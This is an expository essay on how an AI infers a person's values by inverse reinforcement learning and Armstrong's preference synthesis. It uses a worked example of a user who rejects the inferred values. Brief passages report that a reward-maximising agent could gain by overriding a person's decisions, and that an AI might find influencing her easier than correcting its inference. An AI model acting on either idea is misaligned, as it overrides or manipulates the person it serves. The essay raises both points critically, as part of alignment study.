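# When People Reject the Values an AI Infers for Them

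## How an AI infers a person's values, and what the person's rejection can mean

An AI system that acts for a person needs information about what that person wants. People seldom write this down, and those who try leave most of it out, so researchers have built methods for inferring it from what people say and do. The person may disagree with the result. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, have not settled how the system should interpret that disagreement.

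Suppose an assistant has three years of messages, calendar entries and job applications from a user named Ruth. She has twice turned down an offer from a young company with better prospects and stayed in her permanent job. When she asks for help planning the coming year, the assistant says she cares more about security than about her career, and Ruth says that isn't true.

A reward function is a rule that gives every outcome a number for how good it is, and here it formally represents what Ruth values. The inferred reward is the reward function that the assistant attributes to her from the evidence it has. To infer it, the assistant also needs a human model, which is a set of assumptions about how Ruth's values lead to what she does and says, including her mistakes. Her answer is a rejection, a statement that the inferred reward is not what she values.

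### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches by trial and error for behaviour that earns a high reward. The reward function is easy to write for chess, where a win can count 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Nobody has one ready for running someone's working life, or even for scrambling an egg, an example that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) borrows from earlier work. Inverse reinforcement learning, which the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, starts with the behaviour and searches for the reward function behind it.

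The AI first describes the person's situation as a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the chance that an action leads from one state to another. It then chooses a form for the reward function with unknown parameters, most simply a weighted sum of features such as security and career, and adds a human model. Next it guesses the weights, uses the human model to predict how a person with those weights would behave, and adjusts the weights to bring the prediction closer to the person's recorded behavior. It repeats the prediction and adjustment until the match is as close as possible.

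A common human model makes the person noisily rational. The chance that she takes action *a* is

P(*a*) = exp(Q(*a*)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(*b*)/σ),

where Q(*a*) is the total value she can expect from *a*, later consequences included, the sum runs over all the actions *b* open to her, and σ measures how noisy her choices are. Such a person usually takes the better option, and slips more often when the options are close.

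Suppose, for illustration, that staying scores 8 for security and 3 for career, while moving scores 4 and 9. If Ruth weights security at 0.7 and career at 0.3, staying is worth 6.5 to her and moving 5.5. With σ at 1, the model gives her a 73 per cent chance of staying on each occasion, and so a 53 per cent chance of staying twice. With the weights swapped, staying is worth 4.5 and moving 7.5, and the chance that she stays twice falls to about 0.2 per cent. An assistant that thought the two weightings equally likely beforehand now considers the first more than two hundred times as likely as the second, and says that Ruth gives more weight to security.

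The method can handle very large problems. Rawat and Rust describe an application to Google Maps, the largest published use they know of, that fitted a route preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. But travellers choose roads every day and have a fair idea of what each will be like, whereas a person chooses a job only a handful of times in her life.

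### One set of choices, many explanations

Even with the right human model, behaviour does not determine the reward. Rawat and Rust explain how many reward functions can produce identical behaviour in one environment but different behaviour when the environment changes. An AI that observes the person in two environments that differ enough can recover the reward up to a constant, which does not affect any choice. This method relies on the human model correctly describing how the person pursues her reward.

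Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), dropped that assumption and asked what an AI can learn if it must also learn how the person plans, which they call the person's planner. A planner *p* takes a reward function *R* and returns a policy π, a rule that gives the person's action in every situation. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits the person if *p*(*R*) = π. They assumed that the AI already knows the policy perfectly, so watching the person further could not help it. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that makes the pair fit. The proof chooses the planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π.

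Two less extreme pairs also fit Ruth's record. In the first, she weights security at 0.7 and career at 0.3 and takes the better option. In the second, she has the opposite weights, but she is afraid of moving and counts the gain to her career at a third of its true size. The 9 becomes a 3, so moving looks worth 3.3 against 4.5 for staying, and she stays. Under the noisy model above, the second Ruth stays twice with a probability of 59 per cent, which fits the record slightly better than the first. The earlier two-hundred-to-one result came from a human model that didn't allow for fear. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help her, because she needs a steadier job if she puts security first, but some encouragement if she puts her career first and is afraid to move. If the assistant wrongly infers that she puts security first and she stays, she loses 3 points by her own measure.

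Mindermann and Armstrong found that an AI that prefers simpler explanations will favour absurd pairs of planner and reward function, if simplicity is measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. One such pair combines a planner that ignores rewards with a reward function that is zero everywhere. Another combines a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person does. A short program can turn the person's policy into either pair. Any pair that fits must itself generate the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy, and the absurd pairs are close to that minimum. A sensible pair is longer because it must include details of each human bias, such as how strong it is, who has it, and why it affects the price people will pay for chocolate more than the price they will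 pay for wine.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* argues for that last step but does not prove it, and the whole result assumes a programming language in which a few basic operations have short programs. A related point is better supported. If you start with a planner and reward function that fit a person's behavior, then reverse the reward function and make the planner seek what it used to avoid, the new pair fits just as well and is hardly any longer. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite. An appendix to the paper shows that counting a program's running time along with its length does not help.

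Yet people regularly infer each other's wishes, and often agree about them. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions about what a person is likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these assumptions normative because observation alone can't supply them, but an AI could borrow them from people. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and colleagues (2022) found that small errors in the human model can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong if an adversary chooses them. More encouragingly, they also found that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model. The idea that Ruth always does what she likes least can be dismissed, but the idea that she is a frightened careerist is harder to dismiss because such people are familiar.

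Ruth's own word can't settle on its own whether she is a careerist or a lover of security, because her rejection is also behaviour. Her policy covers everything she does, including what she says, so a human model has to explain why she says no as well as why she stayed. She would say no if she were a careerist reporting honestly, but also if she were a lover of security who finds ambition more respectable and says what she would like to be true. Trusting her word over her choices is one more normative assumption that the data did not supply, though probably a good one most of the time. Mindermann and Armstrong considered using people's assessments of their own rationality but saw no simple solution there, because what people report about their own values shifts with things as trivial as the order of the questions, and people are partly blind to their own biases.

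### Four readings of a rejection

Ruth may be correcting the assistant. Perhaps she knew from a friend who worked at the second company that it was about to lose its funding, and no message in the record mentions this. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) study this kind of gap in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In healthcare, for instance, an expert's decision can look poor only because the data omit something the expert saw, and standard methods may then learn a misleading reward from it. The researchers look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions appear optimal.

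The AI's model of how a person makes decisions can also be wrong, even when the record of the person's behavior is complete. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a simulated driving task with 100 runs by a driver with limited attention, in which fitting rewards alone could not capture the driver's behavior. An AI may get no warning of such a failure. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that when the assumed decision model is wrong, the inference method still produces a well-defined reward, which may not be the person's.

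But Ruth may be mistaken about herself. She has thought of herself as ambitious since she was a student, but whenever she has a choice, she prefers the quiet life. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (Armstrong, 2018) gives the example of people who strive to be slim when they really want something they expect slimness to bring, such as health or status. This reading is plausible, but it is dangerously convenient for an AI, which need never give up an inference if it can always attribute the disagreement to the person's confusion. In another appendix, Mindermann and Armstrong take such reasoning further, arguing that an agent that maximises an imperfectly rational person's reward stands to gain by overriding her decisions, if only to make her pursue that reward efficiently.

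Ruth may instead object to being told what her values are. She might say over dinner that security matters most to her, and still resent hearing it from software that has read her mail. This is an objection to process, in which a person rejects having their values inferred, announced or imposed, whether or not the inference is right. In an objection to content, a person rejects what the AI inferred, as in "these are not my values". Ruth objects to content when she corrects the assistant, and also when she is mistaken about herself, since she still means what she says about her values. People can make both objections at once, saying that the inference is wrong and that their values are none of the AI's business.

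An objection to process does not bear on whether the inference is accurate. Ruth's objection tells the assistant nothing about how she values security and career, but it does show that she dislikes remarks of this sort, which may be one of her stronger preferences. Some objections to process depend on who is speaking or on what the software means to do next. The most extreme is unconditional rejection, which the person would make whatever reward the AI inferred. The usual theory does little to account for any of these objections. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), which is about AI models under evaluation, lists among the usual conditions for identifying a reward that behaviour does not depend on how the observer collects the data. Ruth breaks that condition too, because she is responding to the observer.

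The remaining possibility is that the inference was right when the evidence came in, but the person's values have since changed. For example, a colleague Ruth's age may have died, and she no longer wants to spend her best years being safe. A change in circumstances alone would not make the inference out of date. If she wanted security for her children's sake and they have left home, the same reward function now recommends a different job. Most methods that allow for human error do not account for changing values. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) reviews earlier work on uncertain and suboptimal people, which assumes that their policy stays fixed over time.

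Even an obvious change in behaviour can leave a person's values in doubt. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong imagines a machine that presses one button until an observer flips a switch, then presses another. The switch may have overridden the machine's preferences, freed it from a constraint, or changed its preferences, and its complete program is compatible with all three. One reader objected that the question makes no more sense than asking for the values of a retractable pen. Armstrong replied that considerations of doubtful relevance similarly sway many human values, the ones people have not examined much. I think the objection is fair for any such toy machine, but Ruth does have values, and her new answer could come from a change in them, from an old wish she finally feels free to voice, or from pressure from her friends.

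### What evidence would tell them apart

Unless Ruth values security and her career equally, one matters more to her. If she would reject both "you care more about security" and "you care more about your career", at least one of her answers does not accurately reflect her values, and she is probably objecting to the process. The assistant can check this without telling her anything it believes is false, by asking for her own ranking before it offers a view. If she puts security first when asked, but rejects the same ranking when the software announces it a week later, she may be objecting to the announcement rather than the ranking.

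A correction usually comes with reasons that the assistant can check. When Ruth mentions the failing company, the assistant adds the fact to the record and fits the weights again. If, in the invented figures, the move offered 2 for career instead of 9, then moving was worth 2.6 to a careerist and staying was worth 4.5, so even a careerist who felt no fright would have stayed. The refusal is no longer evidence that Ruth values security, and her "no" to the inferred values now implies that she will accept the next sound offer. The dates of her choices help to distinguish a mistaken inference from a changed value. If her values have changed, the security weighting should still explain her old choices and fail only on the recent ones, whereas a fault in the record or in the human model can spoil the fit at any date.

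Self-deception is the hardest to establish. The natural test is to see what Ruth does when she has good information and time to think, and how she feels about it afterwards. The assistant might show her how people in similar jobs fared after such a move. If her career comes first and her fear rests on a misjudgement, she should now go, whereas if she values security more and misjudged nothing, she should still stay. If she stays but insists that her career comes first, the assistant has some reason to think she is wrong about herself. However, she might also stay because her fear is too deep for the figures to dispel, even though her career does come first.

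Every test of this kind relies on a human model. In an example from Mindermann and Armstrong, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want the money and think, based on the odds, that her hand is better, or she may want to please Bob by losing and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is better. Mindermann and Armstrong grant that in practice an observer could tell which by watching her on other occasions, but the observer would already be relying on many assumptions about what people are like. Similarly, more evidence about Ruth helps an assistant choose between readings only as far as its assumptions about her are sound.

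If the evidence does point to an objection to process, the assistant still has to decide what to do about it. An unconditional objection is the hardest to handle, because no better inference would satisfy the person. Armstrong raised this case in his 2018 post and left three questions open. Can an AI ignore a disagreement that would be the same whatever it inferred? If the person would disagree more with some inferences than with others, can the AI try to minimize that disagreement and trade it off against the person's other values? How should anyone model a value whose whole content is that the inferred reward is incorrect?

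## The person who rejects any reward the AI computes

In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, Armstrong sets out a procedure, the resolution process Θ, that turns one person's contradictory values into a single reward function for an AI to pursue. He asks only that the result be adequate. It should not lead to disaster by the person's current values, and a value she holds strongly should strongly influence it, unless her other values point firmly the other way. He doesn't aim for an elegant theory because he thinks the elegant ones, such as the view that only pleasure and suffering count, leave out most of what people care about. Near the end of the post, under the heading "You're not the boss of me!", he describes a value that the procedure cannot easily accommodate.

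### From value statements to a reward function

The procedure starts with the many statements a person might agree with about what she values, such as "I like eating bacon". For each statement *v*, the AI estimates a weight *w*(*v*) between 0 and 100 for how firmly she accepts it. A weight of 0 can mean that she has never thought about the matter or that she has considered and dismissed it. The AI also estimates endorsements, written θ, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how far the statement counts for or against each reward function and each other statement. Armstrong sets every statement's endorsement of itself to zero to block the simplest kind of self-reference.

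For statements that concern only rewards, the process is a weighted sum,

Θ = Σ *w*(*v*) θ(*v*, *R*) *R*,

taken over all statements *v* and all reward functions *R*.

Armstrong's example is the choice between eating bacon and keeping slim. The bacon reward *R*b is 1 for someone who always indulges and 0 for someone who never does, and the slimness reward *R*s is the reverse. Suppose Ruth accepts "I like eating bacon" with weight 40 and "I want to keep slim" with weight 60, and each statement endorses its own reward with weight 1. The process returns 40*R*b + 60*R*s. Armstrong doesn't give the reward values between the two extremes, so the middle rows below are invented, as are all the weights.

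| Diet | Bacon reward | Slimness reward | Total with weights 40 and 60 | Total with weights 40 and 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacon every day | 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Bacon every other day | 0.75 | 0.6 | 66 | 54 |
| Bacon at weekends | 0.5 | 0.8 | 68 | 52 |
| No bacon | 0 | 1 | 60 | 40 |

With weights of 40 and 60, the AI plans for bacon at weekends. Suppose Ruth also accepts "I'm not worried about my weight", with a weight of 20 and an endorsement of −1 for the slimness reward. The weight on slimness drops from 60 to 40, and the AI plans for bacon every other day instead.

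If she accepted the new statement at 80, the plain sum would give slimness a weight of −20, and the AI would try to make her gain weight, which she never asked for. Armstrong therefore adds a floor, so that a negative endorsement can cancel a reward but can't push its weight below zero. In a reply to a reader, he separates "I want to be thin", "I want to be fat" and "I don't want to care about my weight", and treats the last as counting against both the slimness reward and its opposite.

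Ruth may have no view on some things, such as liposuction, and the view she forms could depend on whether she first hears it described as lazy people cheating or as efficient people optimising. So Armstrong replaces the weight she gives something now with an expected future weight. The AI imagines futures in which she forms a view without undue influence from the AI, and averages the weights she would give there, counting later days a little less. With his sample discount factor of 999/1000 a day, a view she holds in 23 months counts about half as much as one she holds today. He calls choosing those futures a critical problem that he has yet to solve.

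Setting weights based on a prediction of what a person will do can itself lead her to reject the result. Someone who sees herself as disciplined may give slimness a high weight today, while the AI predicts that she will give up once dieting becomes unpleasant and so sets the weight low. The AI then tells her that slimness matters little to her when she sincerely believes it matters a great deal.

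Statements can also concern other statements. "Short-term values are less important" has an endorsement of −1 for "I like eating bacon". Such statements can refer to each other in a circle, so Armstrong puts them in an order, lets each adjust only the ones after it, and averages the results over every possible order. If Ruth accepts the statement about short-term values at 20, her liking for bacon has a weight of 20 in the half of the orders where that statement comes earlier and 40 in the other half, so it ends at 30. The process gives definite weights even if two statements each have an endorsement of −1 for the other. If they start at 30 and 20, they end at 20 and 10.

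### Writing the objection down

Armstrong labels the troublesome value v12 and writes it as {Θ incorrectly computes my values}. People with this value would, on principle, "declare and decide" that their reward was something other than what the AI computed. He doesn't say what v12 should endorse, and none of the obvious candidates work.

Perhaps v12 counts against every reward in the result. If Ruth accepts it at 30 with an endorsement of −1 for each reward, then 40 and 60 become 10 and 30, and the best diet is no bacon, with 30 points against 29 for weekends. Her objection to the AI's involvement would lose her the weekend bacon, because a flat deduction takes a larger share of the weaker value. The result would also depend on how finely the AI divides her rewards. If it had listed the taste and smell of bacon separately, at 20 each, the deduction would have wiped out both.

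Ruth's objection wasn't about bacon in particular, so it seems fairer to lower all the weights in proportion. If the AI cuts them by a quarter, to 30 and 45, the weekend diet scores 51 and the every-other-day diet scores 49.5. The diets rank in the same order as before, because multiplying a reward function by a positive number never changes the best policy. Her objection now makes no difference until it reaches full strength, when every weight is zero and the AI has no reason to prefer any diet. Neither outcome meets Armstrong's condition that a strong value should strongly influence the result.

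Ruth might instead disapprove of the process, and the 2018 post allows for such values. Armstrong calls the procedure described so far Θ0 and treats it as one of a set of possible procedures. Statements can endorse or oppose any of them, and the final reward is the sum of what the procedures return, weighted by those endorsements. Suppose procedure A returns 40 and 60, while procedure B, which gives more weight to what people say after reflection, returns 20 and 80. If Ruth objects to A, the AI can rely on B, and there is no paradox. But v12 is about Θ, which is whatever process the AI ends up using. Once the AI switches to B, her objection applies to B and counts in favor of A again. Mixing A and B doesn't solve the problem, because the mixture is then the process she objects to.

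Averaging over orders can't help here. It avoids circularity by letting each statement affect only later ones, but the result rejected in v12 comes after all the statements, including v12. Armstrong also admits that the weights for choosing among procedures still come from Θ0. If a person rejects Θ0, her rejection is therefore weighted using Θ0.

The remaining candidate treats v12 as a wish for distance between the reward Ruth declares and the reward the AI computes. This is the opposite of another value in the post, a wish to agree with the AI. Suppose Ruth divides 100 points between slimness and bacon and declares 60 for slimness. If only distance counted, the AI would do best to compute 0 for slimness, which is nothing like what she wants. If her declaration also depends on what the AI tells her, the calculation may never settle. For example, the AI computes 60 and she declares 40, so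 the AI computes 40 to match and she declares 60. Some patterns of reaction do have a fixed point. But the encoding is wrong about what she wants in any case, because someone who says a calculation is wrong is not usually asking for it to be wrong.

### Numbered levels

A reader of the post proposed another way to handle self-reference, in which each value would have a level. Values at level 0 would refer to concrete reward functions, and values at each higher level would endorse or oppose only values at the level directly below. For any finite number of levels, there is exactly one answer. The reader suggested taking the limit as the number of levels grows, but noted that the limit might not exist because the answer could alternate between odd and even levels.

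Ruth rejects any reward the AI computes, so her objection can't have just one level. The AI has to place a copy of it at every level above the reward. With no copies, the reward stands. One copy cancels it, a second cancels the first and restores the reward, and the answer keeps alternating forever as copies are added.

A half-hearted objection does settle. Suppose each copy removes a fraction *k* of whatever it is aimed at. The share of the reward that survives with *n* levels of objection is then

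*s*(*n*) = 1 − *k* *s*(*n*−1), with *s*(0) = 1.

If *k* is one half, the share goes 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and approaches two thirds. In general, it approaches 1/(1 + *k*) whenever *k* is below 1. But this shrinks every reward by the same proportion, so replacing 40 and 60 with two thirds of each leaves the recommended diet unchanged, as the earlier proportional cut did. At full strength, when *k* is 1, the share alternates endlessly, and averaging it would also leave the diet unchanged because it halves every reward.

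In an earlier post, *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong allowed only three levels of meta-preference because the answer might not converge over arbitrarily many. His examples show why more than one level is useful. Most people would like their choice between two dishes not to depend on a third that they don't order. Yet someone who takes the second-largest slice of cake, so as not to seem greedy, breaks that rule for a good reason, and a preference at the next level up can allow this exception. Three levels work well enough in the cake example. But when someone rejects the reward unconditionally and at full strength, the number of levels determines whether the reward survives, since three levels of objection cancel it and two or four would keep it.

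### When the AI may ignore the objection

Armstrong wasn't sure that the problem needed solving, since the AI might ignore a constant disagreement and weigh one that varied against other considerations. Let *U*(*R*) be how well Ruth does by her own values when the AI acts on *R*, and let *d*(*R*) be the penalty for her disagreement. The AI looks for the *R* with the highest *U*(*R*) − *d*(*R*). If *d* is 15 for every *R*, every total falls by the same amount, so the same *R* still has the highest total.

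This works only if the AI must act on some inferred reward. It could also leave Ruth to plan her own meals. Suppose she would then do slightly worse by her own measure, at 58 instead of 68, but would have nothing to object to. Her objection to the inferred reward takes 15 off the 68, leaving 53, so she is better off planning for herself. An objection that applies equally to every inference can't help the AI choose between them, but it can be a reason to make none, or to not tell her the inference if she objects only to hearing it.

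The AI also needs to know that the disagreement is constant. Ruth has responded to at most a few inferences, so the AI has to use a human model to predict her answers to the rest. Her values must also stay the same. Armstrong's phrase "declare and decide" covers two different reactions. If Ruth only declares that slimness matters less to her than the AI thinks, the computed reward may still be right. But if she decides that it matters less, and starts eating bacon on Mondays as a result, her values have changed in response to the AI's announcement, and a reward that was right before is now wrong.

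To trade off Ruth's disagreement, the AI needs a common scale for her annoyance, her breakfasts and her waistline. The resolution process needs such a scale even for ordinary values, and Armstrong doesn't explain how to find one. The trade-off also assumes that her disagreement varies because she minds being told some things more than others. But she may instead protest most when the inference is least accurate. Her protest is then evidence about the weights, and once the AI has corrected them, it should not also count the protest as a separate harm. If the AI gains by reducing disagreement, influencing Ruth may also be easier than improving its inference.

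### The 2019 research agenda

In June 2019 Armstrong made the resolution process part of a research agenda for turning a person's preferences into a utility function, which serves as the reward function here. The agenda starts with partial preferences, which are comparisons people make within their own mental models, such as preferring to be rich rather than poor with everything else unchanged. The AI would find these preferences by asking short hypothetical questions or predicting the answers. It would then weight the preferences and add them up, using the person's meta-preferences to adjust the weights.

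The objection still applied after the redesign. In section 4.5, Armstrong describes a human tendency to reject values simply because they are imposed, and compares it to a preference for rejecting the output of any synthesis process. He believes almost everyone has this tendency to a weak degree. Formally self-contradictory preferences seem solvable to him, but this tendency worries him more in practice. He finds it "not at all clear" what happens when an AI tells people what they really prefer and they almost inevitably disagree.

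A rule in section 2.7, earlier in the agenda, excludes v12. It lets people's preferences about the synthesis shape the result only if they concern how the AI carries out the synthesis, not the final form of what it produces. For example, the rule allows "give simple preferences extra weight" but not "the result should be simple." The AI can apply the first preference as it works, but to apply the second it would need the result before it had finished producing it. Ruth's complaint that the result is wrong is about the finished result, so the rule excludes it.

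She could rephrase her rejection as an instruction about the procedure, such as "give what I say more weight than what you infer from my behaviour". The rule allows this, and it might satisfy someone whose real complaint is that the AI doesn't listen. But someone who rejects any reward the AI computes would also reject the one it computed by following her instruction.

There is also some reason to favor the rule. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* warns that people often make remarks about how to reason about their values that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them. It does not discuss v12, but v12 would be a good example, because an AI that gave it full effect would have no reward left to pursue, even though Ruth presumably still wants ordinary things such as breakfast.

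Section 4.5 then compares the objection to a gratification, a term Armstrong introduced in *Gratification* for a pleasure or preference concerning how something happens. For example, a person may care about how she solves a problem as well as about having the solution. Armstrong suggests that people who reject a synthesis of their values are likewise objecting to how it was imposed on them, not to the outcome itself.

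The comparison helps more with the problem than any of the encodings above. The utility function in the agenda can depend on history, since people care about such things as not speaking ill of the dead. Ruth's wish to work out her values for herself can then be a preference like any other, and an AI that announces them to her produces a history she likes less. This preference doesn't refer to whether the computation is correct, so the circularity disappears. The AI can give the preference a weight, which can affect what it does, for example by leading it to ask a question instead of making an announcement.

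The weight may also be hard to offset. Armstrong counts gratifications among identity preferences, which concern the kind of person one is. He suggests combining these with a smoothed version of the minimum, so that the total depends mostly on the least satisfied preference. For example, suppose one plan serves Ruth's wish to be healthy at 10 and her wish to make up her own mind at 2, while a second plan serves both at 5. The first plan wins 12 to 10 if the scores are added, but the second wins 5 to 2 if the minimum is used. Under Armstrong's method, then, an AI couldn't easily compensate Ruth for being told what she wants by making her healthier.

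The AI could, however, involve Ruth in constructing the utility function, perhaps by making a first version and refining it with her. Armstrong credits this suggestion to Tim Genewein. If her objection is a gratification, this is a sensible response, because weights she helped choose have a different history from identical weights handed to her. The response is weaker if she means what she says, because her complaint in v12 is that the result is incorrect, not that she dislikes how the AI arrived at it.

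Armstrong did not treat the comparison as a solution. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (September 2019), he said his two main conceptual worries about the agenda were that people would reject the values assigned to them and that they would want to go on improving morally. He expected people in general to reject a synthesis whatever its content, largely because something had synthesised it and given it to them. He called this a perfectly fine meta-preference but said he had no way of capturing it in the system, because it amounts to an informal Gödel statement: "The best synthesis process is the one that wasn't used."

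The logician Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, a sentence that means, in effect, that the system cannot prove it. The sentence is true, and adding it as an axiom only creates a new system with a new sentence of the same kind. Similarly, any process that accounts for Ruth's objection produces a new result for her to object to. But unlike Gödel's sentence, her objection could be false. The AI may have inferred her values correctly, and she may be refusing to admit it.

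Armstrong's later work took up other parts of the problem. His *Full toy model for preference learning* is meant to cover almost all of sections 2 and 3 of the agenda, but the objection is in section 4. In another podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (September 2022), he put concept extrapolation at the centre of alignment. Concept extrapolation means extending a concept to cases unlike those the AI learned it from. This is trivial for a car in a new colour, but much harder when the AI's whole picture of the world changes.

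*The self-unalignment problem* describes a related difficulty, in which a user asks an assistant to help choose a holiday with her partner. The assistant reasons that with more reflection she would realise that she stays with him only because she is afraid of living alone. She could reasonably object that this is false, and also that she had asked for help with a holiday, not with her relationship.

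### What "incorrect" can mean

Armstrong holds that an AI constructs a person's utility function rather than discovering it. Some moral theories say there is one to discover, but in section 4.4 of the agenda he points out that none of them offers an effective way to find it. He thinks it would be highly dangerous to proceed as if one did. His own method depends from the start on a few arbitrary choices. If he is right, it isn't obvious what Ruth is claiming when she says the result is incorrect.

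Some of what Ruth might mean is still a matter of fact. The agenda places preferences in people's mental models, so the AI can be wrong about what she thinks when she pictures a weekend without bacon. It can also make an arithmetic mistake, or return something she would regard as a disaster, and so fail Armstrong's own test of adequacy. These are complaints about a particular result and would no longer apply if the AI corrected the fault, whereas an unconditional rejection would still stand.

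The arbitrary choices, however, can change which diet comes out best for Ruth. When she accepted that short-term values are less important, averaging over orders lowered the weight of bacon from 40 to 30. *Learning (meta-)preferences* instead gives higher-order preferences precedence over lower ones, and the weight would fall to 20 if the AI always applied her remark first. With slimness at 60, the best diet in the table is bacon at weekends if bacon has a weight of 30, but no bacon if it has a weight of 20. No fact about Ruth makes either rule the correct one. Armstrong hopes that such choices won't matter much and that every reasonable version will avoid disaster. He may be right, but people also care about many outcomes that are less serious than a disaster.

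Ruth's "no" then makes better sense as a claim about who has the authority to decide. If someone has to make an arbitrary choice about how to combine her values, she can reasonably ask why it should be the AI. Letting her choose the rule for combining them would answer that claim, though someone who rejects everything might reject even her own choice once the AI read it back to her.

One reader of the agenda concluded, more radically, that once the designers have specified a human model and a procedure, there are no further "actual preferences" for the AI to check its answer against, and that the task was always to model people as they want to be modelled. Armstrong replied that this was partly why he spoke of synthesis rather than learning. By that standard, a person who doesn't want an AI to model her at all has no correct utility function. She would be right to reject every one the AI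 computed, but the AI would learn nothing from her rejections about which diet to plan.

If there is a fact about Ruth's values and it takes the form of a reward function, she can't be right to reject every reward function. But her values may not take that form. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences miss much of what people's values mean to them, and that a utility function neglects the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures one against the other. If Ruth's security and her career are incommensurable, every pair of weights misdescribes her, and she would be right to reject them all. An AI that ignored her answer because it never varied would keep looking for the right weights when there were none.

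## The person who changes their answer once the inference is announced

Suppose Ruth does weigh security and career on the same scale, but responds to any weight the assistant announces by giving her own. The assistant is then much like a pollster whose readers haven't voted yet, because Ruth will hear its claim about her and can make it false.

Let *w* be the weight, between 0 and 1, that the assistant announces for Ruth's security, with the remainder going to her career. The reaction function *D* gives the weight she declares after hearing *w*. An announcement counts as correct here when *D*(*w*) = *w*, which means only that Ruth declares the same weight she heard. Such a weight is a fixed point of *D*.

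### Two reaction functions

Two hypothetical versions of Ruth respond differently when the assistant announces the weight *w* it thinks she gives to security. The first declares a weight of *D*(*w*) = 0.9 − 0.5*w*, so the higher the announced weight, the lower the one she declares. The second declares 0.8 if the announced weight is 0.5 or less, and 0.2 if it is higher.

| Announced weight | First Ruth declares | Second Ruth declares |
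|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.775 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 0.525 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The first Ruth agrees when the assistant announces 0.6, the solution to *w* = 0.9 − 0.5*w*, although she looks like a committed contrarian because she pushes back against high and low announcements alike. The assistant could also approach 0.6 by trial. If it starts at 0.8 and keeps announcing her latest answer, it moves to 0.5, 0.65, 0.575 and 0.6125, halving its distance from 0.6 each time.

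Calculation can find an answer the person would accept even when trial and error doesn't. In the slimness example, the AI and Ruth kept swapping 60 and 40. Their exchange fits the rule *D*(*w*) = 1 − *w*, under which she would have accepted 50 at once. A long run of rejections therefore doesn't prove that the person would reject every announcement.

With the second Ruth, every announcement does fail. If the assistant announces 0.5 or less, she answers 0.8, and if it announces more than 0.5, she answers 0.2. Its best announcement is exactly 0.5, which is still wrong by 0.3.

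### Why an unconditional rejecter has to jump

The second Ruth has no fixed point only because her answer jumps. We can see why by plotting her declared weight against the announced weight and drawing the diagonal where the two are equal. If the announcement is 0, her answer can't be below 0, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal. If the announcement is 1, her answer can't be above 1, so the curve ends on or below it. A curve without a break must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and the announcement at that point is a fixed point.

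A theorem of the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer extends this result to any finite number of values. If Ruth divides a total weight of 1 among security, career and family, each division is a point in a triangle, and her reaction sends each point to a point in the same triangle. The theorem states that a continuous function of this kind leaves at least one point where it was. The shape matters, because rotating a ring can move every point, but the possible weights always form a shape without a hole.

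So a person who rejects every announcement and names different weights each time must react discontinuously. This includes anyone with Armstrong's v12 who can say what her weights are instead. The jump in her answers must be at least twice the minimum distance she keeps from the announcement. If her answer is always at least 0.3 away, some pairs of arbitrarily close announcements must draw answers at least 0.6 apart. The second Ruth declares 0.8 when she hears 0.5 and 0.2 when she hears 0.501. A milder rejecter who always differs by 0.01 needs a jump of only 0.02, which nobody would notice in conversation.

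An assistant is more likely to state its inference in a sentence than as a number, and the second Ruth's behaviour looks less perverse as a response to sentences. At 0.5 the sentence changes from "you care more about your career" to "you care more about security", and a person who objects to whichever one she hears makes the same jump as Ruth. She may also just say no without offering another figure, in which case *D* has no value and the theorem doesn't apply to her.

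### Forecasts that the public hears

Economists argued about the same problem for decades. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern concluded that accurate economic forecasting was generally impossible, because people would respond to an authoritative, widely known forecast in ways that changed the outcome. In *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) use the term "performativity" for a prediction's causal influence on its target. For example, a forecast of heavy traffic can lead drivers to avoid a road, leaving it empty.

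Two replies to Morgenstern in 1954 used Brouwer's theorem. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied prices, and Herbert Simon studied elections in which voters may join the likely winner (the bandwagon effect) or the likely loser (the underdog effect). Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, writes Grunberg and Modigliani's argument as *p* = *R*(*P*), where *P* is the public forecast of a price and *p* is the price that results. If *R* is continuous and bounded, some forecast comes true even after everyone has reacted to it.

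An election can work the same way as the case of the first Ruth. Suppose, with invented figures, that the leading candidate would get 56 per cent of the vote if she were forecast to get 50, because her supporters would see a close race and turn out, but only 51 if she were forecast to get 60. If the result changes evenly between those two forecasts, she would get 54 per cent when forecast to get 54.

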